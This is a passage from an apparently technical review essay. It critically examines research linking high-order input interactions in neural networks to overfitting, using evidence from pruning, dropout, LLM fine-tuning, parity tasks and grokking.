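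The interaction studies include no test on this scale, although one would be feasible. At 35 to 40 seconds per input, computing interactions for 50 inputs on each of 1,000 networks would take about 500 hours on one machine. The test should also check whether interaction order helps predict generalization beyond what flatness already predicts. Random changes to a network's weights produce high-order interactions, so a network that is sensitive to such changes may score badly on both order and flatness for the same reason.

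### Splitting interactions into a decay and a spindle

Cheng and colleagues turned their hypothesis about decay-shaped and spindle-shaped distributions into a method for describing a network. They model the strength at each order as the sum of a decay part, meant to capture generalizable interactions, and a spindle part, meant to capture the others. The spindle part at order m is

β · Γ(αn + 1) / (Γ(m + 1) · Γ(αn − m + 1)),

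where n is the number of input variables and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When αn is a whole number, this is β times the number of ways to choose m variables from αn. The formula assumes that non-generalizable interactions are random noise of the same size at every order. The factor α allows for networks in which only some of the variables interact.

For the decay part, they weaken the interactions of the fully trained network using the closed formula from the noise-based derivation, then multiply the resulting strengths by γ. A noise level δ controls how much the high orders shrink. They choose α, β, δ and γ so that the sum of the two parts is as close as possible to the measured strengths, counting positive and negative effects separately. With ten input variables, this means fitting four parameters to 20 numbers.

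The two shapes are less distinct in the formulas than their names suggest. The table shows the spindle part for ten variables when β is 1.

| α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | Orders 7–10 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 210 | 252 | 210 | 176 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.2, the "spindle" falls with order, just as a decay does. The decay part can also take any shape the trained network has. With δ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 0, it reproduces the fully trained network's strengths exactly, so the spindle part is zero in the best fit, however badly the network has overfitted. The published objective allows this solution. If the method finds a spindle in a fully trained network, either δ has an extra limit or the search stopped before reaching the best fit.

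To test the split, Cheng et al. added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, separately, altered images with a standard adversarial method that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in a calculated direction. They used ResNet-20 on MNIST, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 on the bird photographs. The new interactions formed a spindle in both tests. The fitted spindle part grew with the disturbance, while the decay part changed little.

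The method can therefore detect a random disturbance. Memorizing a wrong label is different, because the network learns a specific response to a specific image. A closer test would be to train networks on data with increasing proportions of wrong labels and check whether the spindle part grows as the proportion rises.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for the spindle in the interactions that networks acquire while overfitting. They calculated these as the absolute difference between the strengths at two points in training, so even a decline at some order counts as new interactions. BERT-Medium was an exception to the expected sequence. In the early phase, when a spindle should have appeared, it had mostly very low-order interactions, perhaps because it had already been trained on a large body of text.

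They acknowledge that the split describes only a general trend. Some interactions in the decay part may fail to generalize, and some in the spindle part may generalize well. The method can't identify which interactions will fail to generalize, and their experiments don't test whether the size of the spindle part predicts how networks rank by loss gap.

### Confusing samples

Averages over many inputs can hide large differences between them. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, report that high-order interactions emerge on only some inputs during overfitting, while the rest keep mostly low-order ones. They call the affected inputs confusing samples and identify them by their average order:

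average order = Σ (k · strength at order k) / Σ (strength at order k).

An input with a strength of 4 at order 1, 2 at order 2 and 2 at order 5 has an average order of 18 / 8 = 2.25.

They compared confusing samples with hard samples, the inputs with the highest average loss during training, in a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 trained on MNIST. Average order and loss were related but not interchangeable. Most hard samples had many high-order interactions, but some had only a few interactions of any order. The networks also classified some confusing samples with high confidence, because many low-order effects supported the correct answer.

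By definition, a confusing sample is one that the network classifies using overfitted features. But the researchers identify these samples by the order of their interactions, which presupposes that order is linked to overfitting. Showing that the network's answers on these inputs are less reliable would require a separate check.

More surprisingly, two networks with similar accuracy had very different confusing samples, even when they had the same architecture. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks that shared some components and differed in others. They treated the first nine convolutional layers of ResNet-56 and the first block of BERT-Tiny as the low layers.

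| What differed between the two networks | Average orders on the same test inputs |
|---|---|
| Low layers | Very different |
| Training data (two separate sets of 1,000 images or 2,000 sentences) | More similar |
| Initial weights of the high layers | Similar |
| Architecture above the low layers (ResNet-56 and ResNet-32) | Similar |

In a further test, two networks trained on separate training sets had similar confusing samples even though they shared only the first layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the randomness of the low layers largely determines which samples are confusing.

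However, they copied the low layers from other trained networks, so the experiments compare different trained layers and do not isolate the random values those layers started from. Masking image patches inside the network may also contribute to the result, because two networks with the same low layers can have identical features to mask, while networks with different low layers have different ones. Masking pixels instead would avoid this. The similarity judgments rest on scatter plots, and would be easier to compare with a correlation coefficient for each pair.

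If the result holds, a high average order reflects the features one network happened to learn as much as the difficulty of the input. Researchers could test whether order ranks images by how unreliably a network classifies them by selecting some images with a high average order in network A and a low one in network B, and others with the reverse. If it does, each network should make more errors on the images for which its own interactions have the higher order. Comparing the networks on the same images would cancel out differences in how hard the images are.

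### Cancelling effects as a warning sign

The group treats cancellation between positive and negative effects as a second sign of overfitting. A simple measure is

cancellation = 1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|,

where the sums run over the effects I in a set of interactions. It is 0 when all the effects have the same sign and 1 when they add up to zero. Effects of +5 and −3, for example, give 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The idea is plausible, since large effects that happen to balance on one input may no longer balance on the next.

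But cancellation can also come from measurement error or from correct rules. Fifty independent effects drawn from the same bell curve around zero typically have a cancellation of about 0.86, whether they reflect overfitting or measurement error. The effects in the "not good" example were −1, 2 and −4, which gives 0.57, although they describe a sensible reading of the phrase. In 2026, Zhang, Ren and Lou measured ratios of net to gross effect that correspond to an average cancellation of about 0.62 in language models and 0.75 in image classifiers.

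Cancellation would therefore be a useful warning sign only if it exceeded the normal level for a given type of network. It would also not be independent of the spindle, because the spindle part in the split by Cheng et al. has equal positive and negative strength at every order and so cancels completely by construction.

### Interactions at different context sizes

Other work by members of the group seems to contradict the spindle. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* that networks have strong simple interactions and strong complex ones, but weak ones in between. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) later reported the same pattern in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models, point-cloud networks and simple networks for tabular data, in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*.

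Both papers use the word "order" for context size. For two input variables i and j and a set S of other variables, their joint effect is

Δ(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

A context-size interaction is the average of Δ over all sets S that contain exactly m variables. It measures how much i and j matter together when m other variables are visible. The strength at context size m is its average absolute value over pairs and inputs, divided by the average across all context sizes. Deng and colleagues divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, so m ranged from 0 to 254. The strength profile was usually U-shaped, high when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible and low at around half.

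The joint effect of i and j in a context S equals the sum of all AND interactions that consist of i, j and any subset of S. A function with a single pairwise AND interaction therefore scores the same at every context size. A higher-order AND interaction contributes only when all its other variables are in the context. The table gives the values for one pair in a ten-variable input, where each interaction includes the pair and has a magnitude of 1.

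| What the function contains | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 6 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AND interaction of order 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One AND interaction of order 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1 |
| One AND interaction of order 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1 |
| One AND interaction of order 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One OR interaction of order 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent random outputs (typical size, relative to m = 0) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1 |

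The last row resolves the apparent contradiction. With independent random outputs, interaction strength forms a U when plotted against context size and a spindle when plotted against the order of AND interactions. Each context-size interaction is an average over contexts, and medium sizes have many different contexts, so random variation mostly averages out. The strength at an AND order is instead a sum of absolute effects, and medium orders have many possible sets, so the sum is large there.

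The two measures can give very different results for an OR interaction. If a network recognizes the sky from any one of ten patches, the interaction among those patches has the highest possible order, but any two of them have a joint effect only at the smallest context size. Evidence about one measure therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

Deng and colleagues explain the U through the gradients that update the weights during training. They assume that the gradient of Δ has a mean of zero and varies randomly between contexts. The part of an update that comes from context size m is then proportional to

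(n − m − 1) / √(number of contexts of size m).

This is the same averaging effect as in the last row of the table, applied to gradients. With 256 patches, the formula predicts that the strength in the middle is about 10^−38 of the strength at m = 0. The measured dip is far shallower, so the researchers replace n with a smaller number to match the curves. They justify this by arguing that a network's features are highly redundant.

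The U also doesn't show that networks ignore pairs of patches in half-visible images. Two patches could interact strongly in every such context but have a positive effect in some and a negative one in others, so the effects cancel in the average. Averaging the absolute value of Δ within each context size would distinguish cancellation from a true absence of interaction.

### Training networks towards chosen context sizes

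The bottleneck papers also contain the most direct attempt at a causal test. Deng and colleagues add terms to the training loss that encourage or suppress chosen context sizes. Both terms use the difference

Δu = v(S₂) − (r₂ / r₁) · v(S₁),

where S₁ is a random subset of S₂, and the two sets contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of all the input variables. Δu is a weighted sum of context-size interactions. The weights peak near r₁n and are zero beyond r₂n. To encourage these interactions, the researchers train the network to classify images from Δu alone. To suppress them, they train it so that Δu gives every class the same probability.

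They trained three variants to compare with normal networks. The small-context network suppresses context sizes from 0.7n to n, the mid-context network encourages sizes from 0.3n to 0.7n, and the large-context network suppresses sizes from 0 to 0.5n. The printed formula divides by zero for the large-context network, where r₁ = 0, so the experiment must have used a different rule there. The measured profiles shifted as intended.

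The 2025 paper reports training losses and loss gaps, while the 2021 paper gives test accuracies for networks trained in nearly the same way. Each cell lists values for the small-context, normal and large-context networks, in that order.

| Data and network | Loss gap | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.384, 0.580, 0.761 | 87.0, 88.5, 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.396, 0.507, 0.614 | 90.0, 90.5, 90.8 |
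| Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | 1.66, 2.76, 2.88 | 58.7, 56.0, 56.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.75, 2.98, 3.35 | 55.6, 56.2, 55.4 |

The loss gap rises with context size in every row, but accuracy does not consistently fall. On CIFAR-10, the large-context networks had the widest gaps and also the highest accuracy, including with VGG-19. They beat normal networks by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the size of the sampling error for 10,000 test images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small-context network was clearly the most accurate with AlexNet and VGG-19, but not with VGG-16. The mid-context networks stayed within about two points of normal ones throughout.

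The comparison between normal and large-context networks on CIFAR-10 is the most informative because their training losses were equal (0.004 with AlexNet and 0.002 with VGG-16). The large-context networks' wider gap therefore can't be due to a closer fit to the training data. Their accuracy did not drop, so they probably made no more mistakes but were more confident in the ones they made.

The small-context networks also had 12 to 38 times the training loss of normal networks, and many methods that keep a network from fitting its training data closely also narrow the loss gap. The added loss term becomes small when the class scores for an image with 30% of its patches hidden are proportional to those for the full image, so it also trains the network to recognize partly hidden objects. Training on partly hidden images is a common way to reduce overfitting, and it might give the same benefit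 even if context size plays no special role. Training a control network on such images with the ordinary loss would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to recognize partly hidden objects.

Context size had a much larger effect on resistance to adversarial perturbations. On census data, a five-layer network correctly classified 42.4% of the perturbed inputs when trained to rely on small contexts, 38.2% when trained normally, 15.9% when trained to rely on mid-sized contexts and 7.3% when trained to rely on large ones. Relying on large contexts can therefore make a network vulnerable to such perturbations even where ordinary test accuracy barely changes.

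### Dropout and high-order interactions

Independent evidence comes from dropout, a training method that randomly sets some inputs or internal values to zero. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) analyzes dropout using a different definition of interactions. It defines an interaction as the part of a function's variation across the data that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. This definition depends on the distribution of the data and does not require masking an individual input.

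If dropout removes each variable with probability p, an interaction among k variables survives with probability (1 − p)^k, because all k must remain. At p = 0.5, this is 50% for one variable and about 6% for four. Lengerich and colleagues prove that dropout on the inputs shrinks interactions by this factor, apart from a correction that is zero for simple products. Dropout also slows the learning of high-order interactions by the same factor. This offsets the rapid growth in the number of possible interactions as k increases.

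They then trained networks on pure noise, with 1,500 examples of 25 random features and a random target, so every interaction the networks learned was spurious. Dropout reduced the learned effects, especially the high-order ones. In other simulations, networks trained with little dropout overfitted heavily by relying on high-order interactions. Early stopping and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, did not target high-order interactions the way dropout did.

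These results support the link between high-order interactions and overfitting without relying on the group's masking procedure or noise correction. They also suggest that the link arises because there are far more possible combinations of many variables than of few, so more high-order patterns are available to a network that fits noise. This can happen even if an individual high-order interaction is as reliable as a low-order one.

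Lengerich et al. also found that the best dropout rate depends on the task, because suppressing interactions helps when they are spurious but hurts when the correct answer depends on them. They added k random features to a collection of newsgroup texts, along with a new class that was the correct label whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best rate fell from 0.375 with one added feature to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. For predicting demand for shared bicycles, where hours, days and weeks interact, the best rate was zero.

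### Pruning

Pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network, can show which interactions the network can lose without harm. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* follows ResNet-56 and VGG-19, both trained on CIFAR-10, as an algorithm prunes more and more of their parameters. It counts an interaction as preserved if it is still present in the pruned network with the same sign. Low-order interactions are those of orders 1 to 3.

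| | Light pruning | Heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | up to 14.6% | up to 39.7% |
| Parameters removed, VGG-19 | up to 59.8% | up to 77.4% |
| Test accuracy | stays near 92.1% | falls to about 10.3% |
| Low-order strength preserved | 82% | 10% |
| High-order strength preserved | 30% | 1% |
| Cancellation among removed interactions | 0.96 | 0.75 |

Still heavier pruning changed little, because accuracy was already at chance level and nearly all the original interactions were gone.

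The study found a similar but weaker contrast in four language models, three larger ResNets and three vision transformers. The researchers pruned these networks by skipping a single block of layers or removing 3% to 15% of the network's internal dimensions. When pruning did little damage, the network kept about 70% of its low-order strength and 15% of its high-order strength. When pruning raised the test loss substantially, the network kept about 40% and 10%. Harmful pruning also removed about 35% of the interactions' generalizable strength, compared with 10% for harmless pruning.

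A network can evidently lose most of its original high-order interactions without becoming less accurate, but this doesn't show that it also overfits less. If these interactions cause the gap between training and test loss, light pruning should narrow the gap. Measuring the gap before and after pruning would test this directly. It would also be important to measure the high-order interactions that pruning adds, because a small change to the weights might replace the original ones with just as many new ones.

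The cancellation figures are less informative than they seem. All the interactions on an input add up to the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input. If pruning barely changes these two outputs, the total stays nearly the same, so the removed effects must almost cancel unless other interactions change to make up for the loss. High cancellation is therefore expected whenever pruning is harmless, and lower cancellation is partly another way of describing a changed output.

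The study also tried to make networks easier to prune by training two together from different random starting points and penalizing interactions that the two did not share. On Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 and AlexNet networks trained this way kept their accuracy at higher levels of pruning than ordinary ones. This shows that interactions can usefully guide training, but the penalty applies to unshared interactions of every order, so the result does not isolate the effect of high-order interactions.

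### Fine-tuning language models

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* applies the two-phase account to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train an existing language model further on examples of good answers. The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using data on emotions, law and general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

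Most of the removal happened in about the first 1,000 steps. The interactions that disappeared were mostly high-order, almost entirely cancelled one another, and had almost no match in a language model of a different architecture. Usually, more than half of the strength of the surviving interactions had a match. After that early period, the models mainly gained high-order, cancelling interactions while the loss gap widened. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and soon begins to overfit, and it recommends using interactions to decide when to stop.

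The way the paper sorts interactions may exaggerate this contrast. An interaction counts as preserved only if it stays above the salience threshold at every measurement. One that dips below the threshold and later returns counts as newly emerged, although the model had it from the start. Strong interactions are more likely to stay above the threshold, and they are also more likely to be salient in another model. Preserved interactions could therefore match more often simply because they are stronger. Comparing preserved and removed interactions of equal initial strength would control for this.

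The paper also reports a lower test loss when the next word is predicted from the preserved interactions alone than from the removed ones alone. This adds little to the finding on cancellation, because effects that sum to zero give log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5, whatever they represent, while effects that mostly favour the correct word give it a higher probability.

The advice to stop early also requires evidence about performance, since a model may still be improving at its task after 1,000 steps even as its loss gap widens. One could stop some training runs based on their interactions and others when held-out loss stops falling, then compare the resulting models on new tasks.

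### Models that see most data once

Most of the image classifiers used to support the two-phase account were trained on the same examples for 256 or 512 epochs, and those in the CIFAR-10 pruning study were trained for 200. By contrast, much of the text used to train large language models usually appears only once or a few times during training.

In a single pass through the data, every batch is new to the network, so the loss on a batch before the update already estimates the test loss. Little gap can therefore open between training and test loss. The group uses this gap to mark the start of overfitting, and its account leaves open whether interactions of increasing order would still appear without it.

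Researchers could test whether the growth of high-order interactions is tied to memorization by training two copies of a network for the same number of steps, one on a small dataset that repeats and the other on a constant supply of new examples. If high-order interactions grow only in the first copy, their growth is closely tied to memorization. If they grow in both, they can grow without overfitting, and a rise in interaction order would be a poor warning sign of overfitting in models trained in a single pass.

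Before fine-tuning began, the language models in the fine-tuning study already had many high-order interactions that other models did not share. If the models trained on most of their original text only a few times, repeated exposure is unlikely to explain all of these interactions. They could instead come from differences between architectures, irregular responses to masked words, or text that the developers repeated more often. Measuring interactions at successive points in the original training of an open model, with a record of how often it trained on each text, would help tell these explanations apart.

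## Tasks whose correct rule involves many inputs

The group treats the growth of high-order interactions as a sign that a network has begun to overfit. In some tasks, however, the correct answer depends on many inputs at once, so a network cannot learn them without high-order interactions. A standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the answer, and if the digits are random, the answer cannot be predicted better than chance from all but one of them.

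### Parity as a sum of AND interactions

In this example, the input is the string 111, and masking a bit changes it from one to zero. The output v is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

| Digits present | Output v | Effect of that set of digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (starting point) |
| Any one | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| All three | 1 | 1 − 3 × 1 − 3 × (−2) = 4 |

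In general, every set of k digits has an effect of (−2)^(k−1). This follows from writing the output as v(T) = ½ − ½(−1)^|T|. The constant ½ cancels in the alternating sum that defines an AND interaction. In the other term, the factor (−1)^|T| offsets the alternating sign, so each of the 2^k subsets contributes −½ · (−1)^k. The total is −½ · (−1)^k · 2^k, which equals (−2)^(k−1).

With three digits, the strengths at orders 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 4. With ten digits, strength rises from 10 at order 1 to 7,680 at order 7, then falls to 512 at order 10, and about 98% of the total is at order 4 or above. Cheng and colleagues associate this spindle-shaped distribution with interactions that do not generalize, yet the network answers every possible string correctly. They also treat cancellation between positive and negative effects as a warning sign, and it is 0.92 for three digits and 1, the maximum,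 for ten.

OR interactions shorten the description but do not make it appear simpler. For three digits, they reduce the smallest possible sum of absolute effects from 13 to 7. Every solution with that sum has a strength of 4 at order 3, so the share at the highest order rises from 31% to 57%. The remaining 3 can be entirely at order 1, entirely at order 2, or split between them, and the optimizer's objective does not favor any of these solutions.

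The group's theory of sparsity does not cover parity, as Ren and Gao acknowledged. Parity also fails the newer conditions in the 2026 overview by Zhang and colleagues, because its average output alternates between 0 and 1 as more variables become visible. Zhang and colleagues report that most inputs to the models they tested meet the conditions.

### Networks that learn parity without overfitting

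Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that ordinary training can find such rules. They studied sparse parity, in which only k of the n digits matter and the network has to learn which ones. In their main experiments they drew new random strings at every step, so the networks had no fixed training set to memorize.

One study tested 15 network configurations on strings of 10, 20 or 30 digits, of which only two, three or four affected the correct answer. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. Most networks showed no visible progress for a long time and then improved suddenly. In a smaller experiment, four-layer networks with quadratic units learned the parity of seven digits out of 30, and of eight out of ten, within 500,000 steps.

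Barak and colleagues did not measure AND interactions, but a network's correct answers largely determine them. Masking a digit by replacing a one with a zero produces another valid string, so a network that classifies all strings correctly is also correct on every masked version. When the rule depends on eight digits and all eight are ones, interactions of order 4 or above make up about 91% of the correct rule's total interaction strength. These networks therefore learned high-order interactions without overfitting.

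Networks could also learn from very noisy labels. In a test with 50-digit strings in which three digits mattered, they still learned the rule when random flips had made about 49% of the labels wrong. Memorizing the wrong labels would not have helped, because the networks kept receiving new strings.

### Low-order shortcuts

A low-order interaction can also be unreliable. Suppose a collection of photographs shows equal numbers of gulls and sparrows, with 95% of the gulls over water and 95% of the sparrows over land. A network could classify them from a single background patch by assigning a probability of 0.95 to the species that usually appears over that background. This requires only one interaction of order 1.

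| Photographs | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95% | 0.20 |
| Test set from the same collection | 95% | 0.20 |
| New location, with half of each species over water | 50% | 1.52 |

The loss gap is zero, although the network has learned nothing about birds. A baseline network trained on the test set would probably learn the same shortcut, so the interaction would count as generalizable. The comparison of two VGG-16 networks in the 2026 overview has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained them on two halves of one dataset, so both networks can learn any shortcut that occurs throughout the dataset.

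A combination of beak, feet and wing shape might need an interaction of order 3 or 4 and still work in the new location. Researchers could distinguish this combination from the background shortcut by training the baseline network on photographs from other places. The bird experiments by Ren and colleagues offer little evidence about how often shortcuts occur, because the group cropped the photographs to the area around the bird to remove the background, which is the most obvious source of shortcuts.

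### How the description changes the order

The same rule can have different orders depending on how the researcher describes it. In the earlier example of a network that recognizes the sky from any one of ten patches, the rule is one OR interaction of order 10. If the researcher uses only AND interactions, the same rule becomes 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 interactions, each with an effect of +1 or −1, and their total strength per order is greatest at order 5.

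Neither description reflects how simple and robust the rule is. The network can still recognize the sky when nine of the ten patches are masked, whereas an AND interaction among ten patches disappears when any one is masked. The OR interaction for the sky and this AND interaction both have order 10, so order measures something different for each kind.

The vocabulary also affects whether interactions carry over between networks. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), another paper from the group, compares AND interactions extracted alone with those extracted by a method that also allows OR interactions. On the same networks, the second method produced sparser interactions, and different networks shared more of them.

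An interaction's order also depends on how the input is divided into variables. The phrase "raining cats and dogs" has order 4 if each word is a variable, but order 1 if the whole phrase is. For language models, the 2026 overview uses hand-picked words and phrases as variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid and selected the ten blocks with the highest average activation, while Ren and colleagues had drawn theirs at random from a finer grid. To check their sparsity conditions, Zhang and colleagues also merged the 25 blocks into 12 pairs, with one block left over. Merging a pair would reduce an interaction between its two blocks from order 2 to order 1.

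Merging variables can make a complex rule look trivial. In the parity example with the string 111, if the first two digits form one variable, masking it changes both digits and leaves the parity unchanged. The only remaining interaction is the third digit's individual effect of 1, so the total strength falls from 13 to 1 and the highest order from 3 to 1.

The baseline value has a similar effect. Barak and colleagues write the digits as +1 and −1, so parity is their product. The table shows the strengths for a function that computes this product exactly, when the input is three +1s.

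| Value used for masking | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking with 0 makes the product zero unless all three digits are present, which leaves a single interaction of order 3. Masking with +1 changes nothing, so no interactions remain. The function and the input are the same in all three rows, so orders can be meaningfully compared only if the division, the baseline and the kinds of interaction stay fixed.

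### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of mathematical operations, such as division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. The network trained on half of the table, with each number represented as a separate symbol. It fitted that half almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000, but came close to 100% after about a million steps.

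In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. They found that the trained network represents numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by combining rotations, using only five main frequencies.

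To follow this method during training, they measured the loss when they kept only the five frequencies in the output and when they removed only those frequencies. They distinguish three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | The network memorizes the training pairs |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method develops while training and test loss stay nearly flat |
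| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes the memorized solution and test loss suddenly drops |

In the group's account, overfitting begins as the network moves from simple interactions to complex ones. On these tasks, the gap between training and test loss opens early and closes late in training. The account does not include this recovery, and explaining it would require a further phase in which the network replaces overfitted interactions with ones that generalize.

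Interaction order cannot show this replacement if the two numbers are the input variables. A memorized table and the rotation method both have to combine the two numbers, so both need an interaction of order 2, the highest order possible with two inputs. Power and colleagues also found that the network never generalized within their training limit on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table as training data. This operation has the same two input variables as division, so order does not explain why the network learned the rule for division but only memorized the training data for this operation.

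The same rule can also take very different amounts of time to learn. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that multiplying a network's initial weights by a constant can turn steady learning into grokking, even when the data, architecture and regularization stay the same. For modular addition, grokking began at a factor of about 0.4.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a common explanation of grokking, in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one and weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking occurred without weight decay in the division experiment by Power and colleagues. However, the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied did not grok without some form of regularization.

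Grokking does not require a neural network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed it in linear regression and other models, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression. If each input variable enters such a model linearly, every interaction has order 1 throughout training. A loss gap can therefore open and close without any change in interaction order.

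### Grokking in sparse parity

Sparse parity is a better test of the interaction account because its solutions can differ in interaction order. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 strings, each with 40 digits, three of which determined the label. The networks first fitted all the training strings while staying near chance on new ones, then suddenly became perfect on the new ones too.

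To see which neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed those with the smallest incoming weights until the predictions changed. After the transition, the network needed only six or eight neurons in each of five runs, a small fraction of the number needed before. A standard construction for three-digit parity also uses eight neurons, each working as an AND gate for one possible pattern of the three digits. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the networks use a variant of this construction, but did not confirm it.

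The interaction account could fit this transition in two ways, depending on how the network first memorizes the strings. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes the early solution as dense and reliant on many incidental patterns in the irrelevant digits. If each of these patterns involves many digits, the average interaction order should fall when the network generalizes. This would support the link between high order and memorization, but the change in order would be opposite to the change during the growth phase.

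Memorization could also be low-order. A function of 40 digits with only a constant and interactions of orders 1 and 2 has 821 coefficients. A linear classifier can usually fit random labels on up to about twice as many examples as it has coefficients, so such a function could probably memorize the labels of 1,000 strings. The parity of three random digits is uncorrelated with any one or two of them, so the function would mostly fit chance patterns in the sample. The order would then have to rise to 3 for the network to generalize, the opposite of what one would expect from the account.

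No published study appears to have measured AND and OR interactions between inputs during grokking. The closest study is *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), which examines synergy between neurons, meaning information they carry together but not separately. It groups the 250 hidden neurons of a network trained on addition modulo 97 into ten clusters. Interactions between neurons can change a great deal while the interaction order of the inputs stays at 2.

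A direct test on sparse parity would take little compute, but researchers could not select ten digits at random, as the group does with image patches. A random selection of ten digits out of 40 includes all three relevant ones only 1.2% of the time and misses all three 41% of the time. Researchers should instead choose the three relevant digits and seven others, set all ten to one, and mask digits by changing them to zero.

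Researchers could then compare the interactions before and after the transition. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a study with 960 training runs, places the transition at the first check where test accuracy exceeds 95%, and researchers could use the same definition. A network that has learned the rule perfectly should have interaction strengths in the ratio 3 : 6 : 4 at orders 1 to 3, and no interactions that involve the other seven digits. Researchers should calculate these strengths from the network's yes-or-no answers, because its raw outputs can vary in size even when every answer is correct.

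Relying on a single task would be unwise, because a measure of hidden progress that gives early warning in one task may give almost none in another. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies existing measures to another task, deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. One of them, the loss from the part of the network's output that matters for the final solution, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss.

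### What remains of the claim

The best reply to these examples is that the group describes a tendency in typical data, and parity is not typical. Ren and colleagues write that high-order interactions "usually" carry a much higher risk of overfitting, and call the patterns learned late in training "probably over-fitted". Part of an object is often enough to recognize it in a photograph, but knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict their parity. Power and colleagues also note that the separation between fitting and generalizing is much more pronounced in their tables than in natural data.

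This reply is reasonable, but it does not hold for all natural data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Some practical tasks also depend on exact combinations of inputs. For instance, a single wrong character can stop a program from running. Barak and colleagues leave open how far tasks such as language processing and program writing contain subtasks that resemble parity.

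A high-order rule can also be reliable. Suppose a learner knows that the answer is the parity of three digits out of 40, but not which three. There are 9,880 possible sets, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 20 examples are enough to identify the right set with 99% probability. For ten digits out of 40, there are about 848 million possible sets, but 37 examples are enough for the same probability. As the dropout experiments also suggested, overfitting is mainly a risk when a learner can assign a separate effect to every combination of inputs.

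A weaker claim holds despite these objections. In natural data where partial evidence usually helps, a high-order interaction is on average less likely than a low-order one to recur in a network trained on other data from the same source. This is true only when the comparison uses the same division of the input, baseline and kinds of interaction, and it does not mean that low-order interactions will work in a new environment.

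Under the weaker claim, a high order suggests overfitting only if it exceeds the order that the task requires. Researchers can calculate the required order exactly for parity. For natural data, they could estimate it by training the same architecture on much more data, and treat only the additional high-order strength in the network trained on less data as a possible sign of overfitting.

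## Simplicity bias and other accounts of what networks learn first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to favor simple functions over complex ones that fit the training data equally well. It is one explanation for why large networks generalize. A network that could memorize its data tends to find a simple rule first, and in natural data simple rules often hold for new examples. The growth phase, in which networks learn interactions of gradually rising order, is one form of this bias. Other researchers have described similar progressions from simple to complex functions using different measures of simplicity, and some have derived them from the equations of gradient descent.

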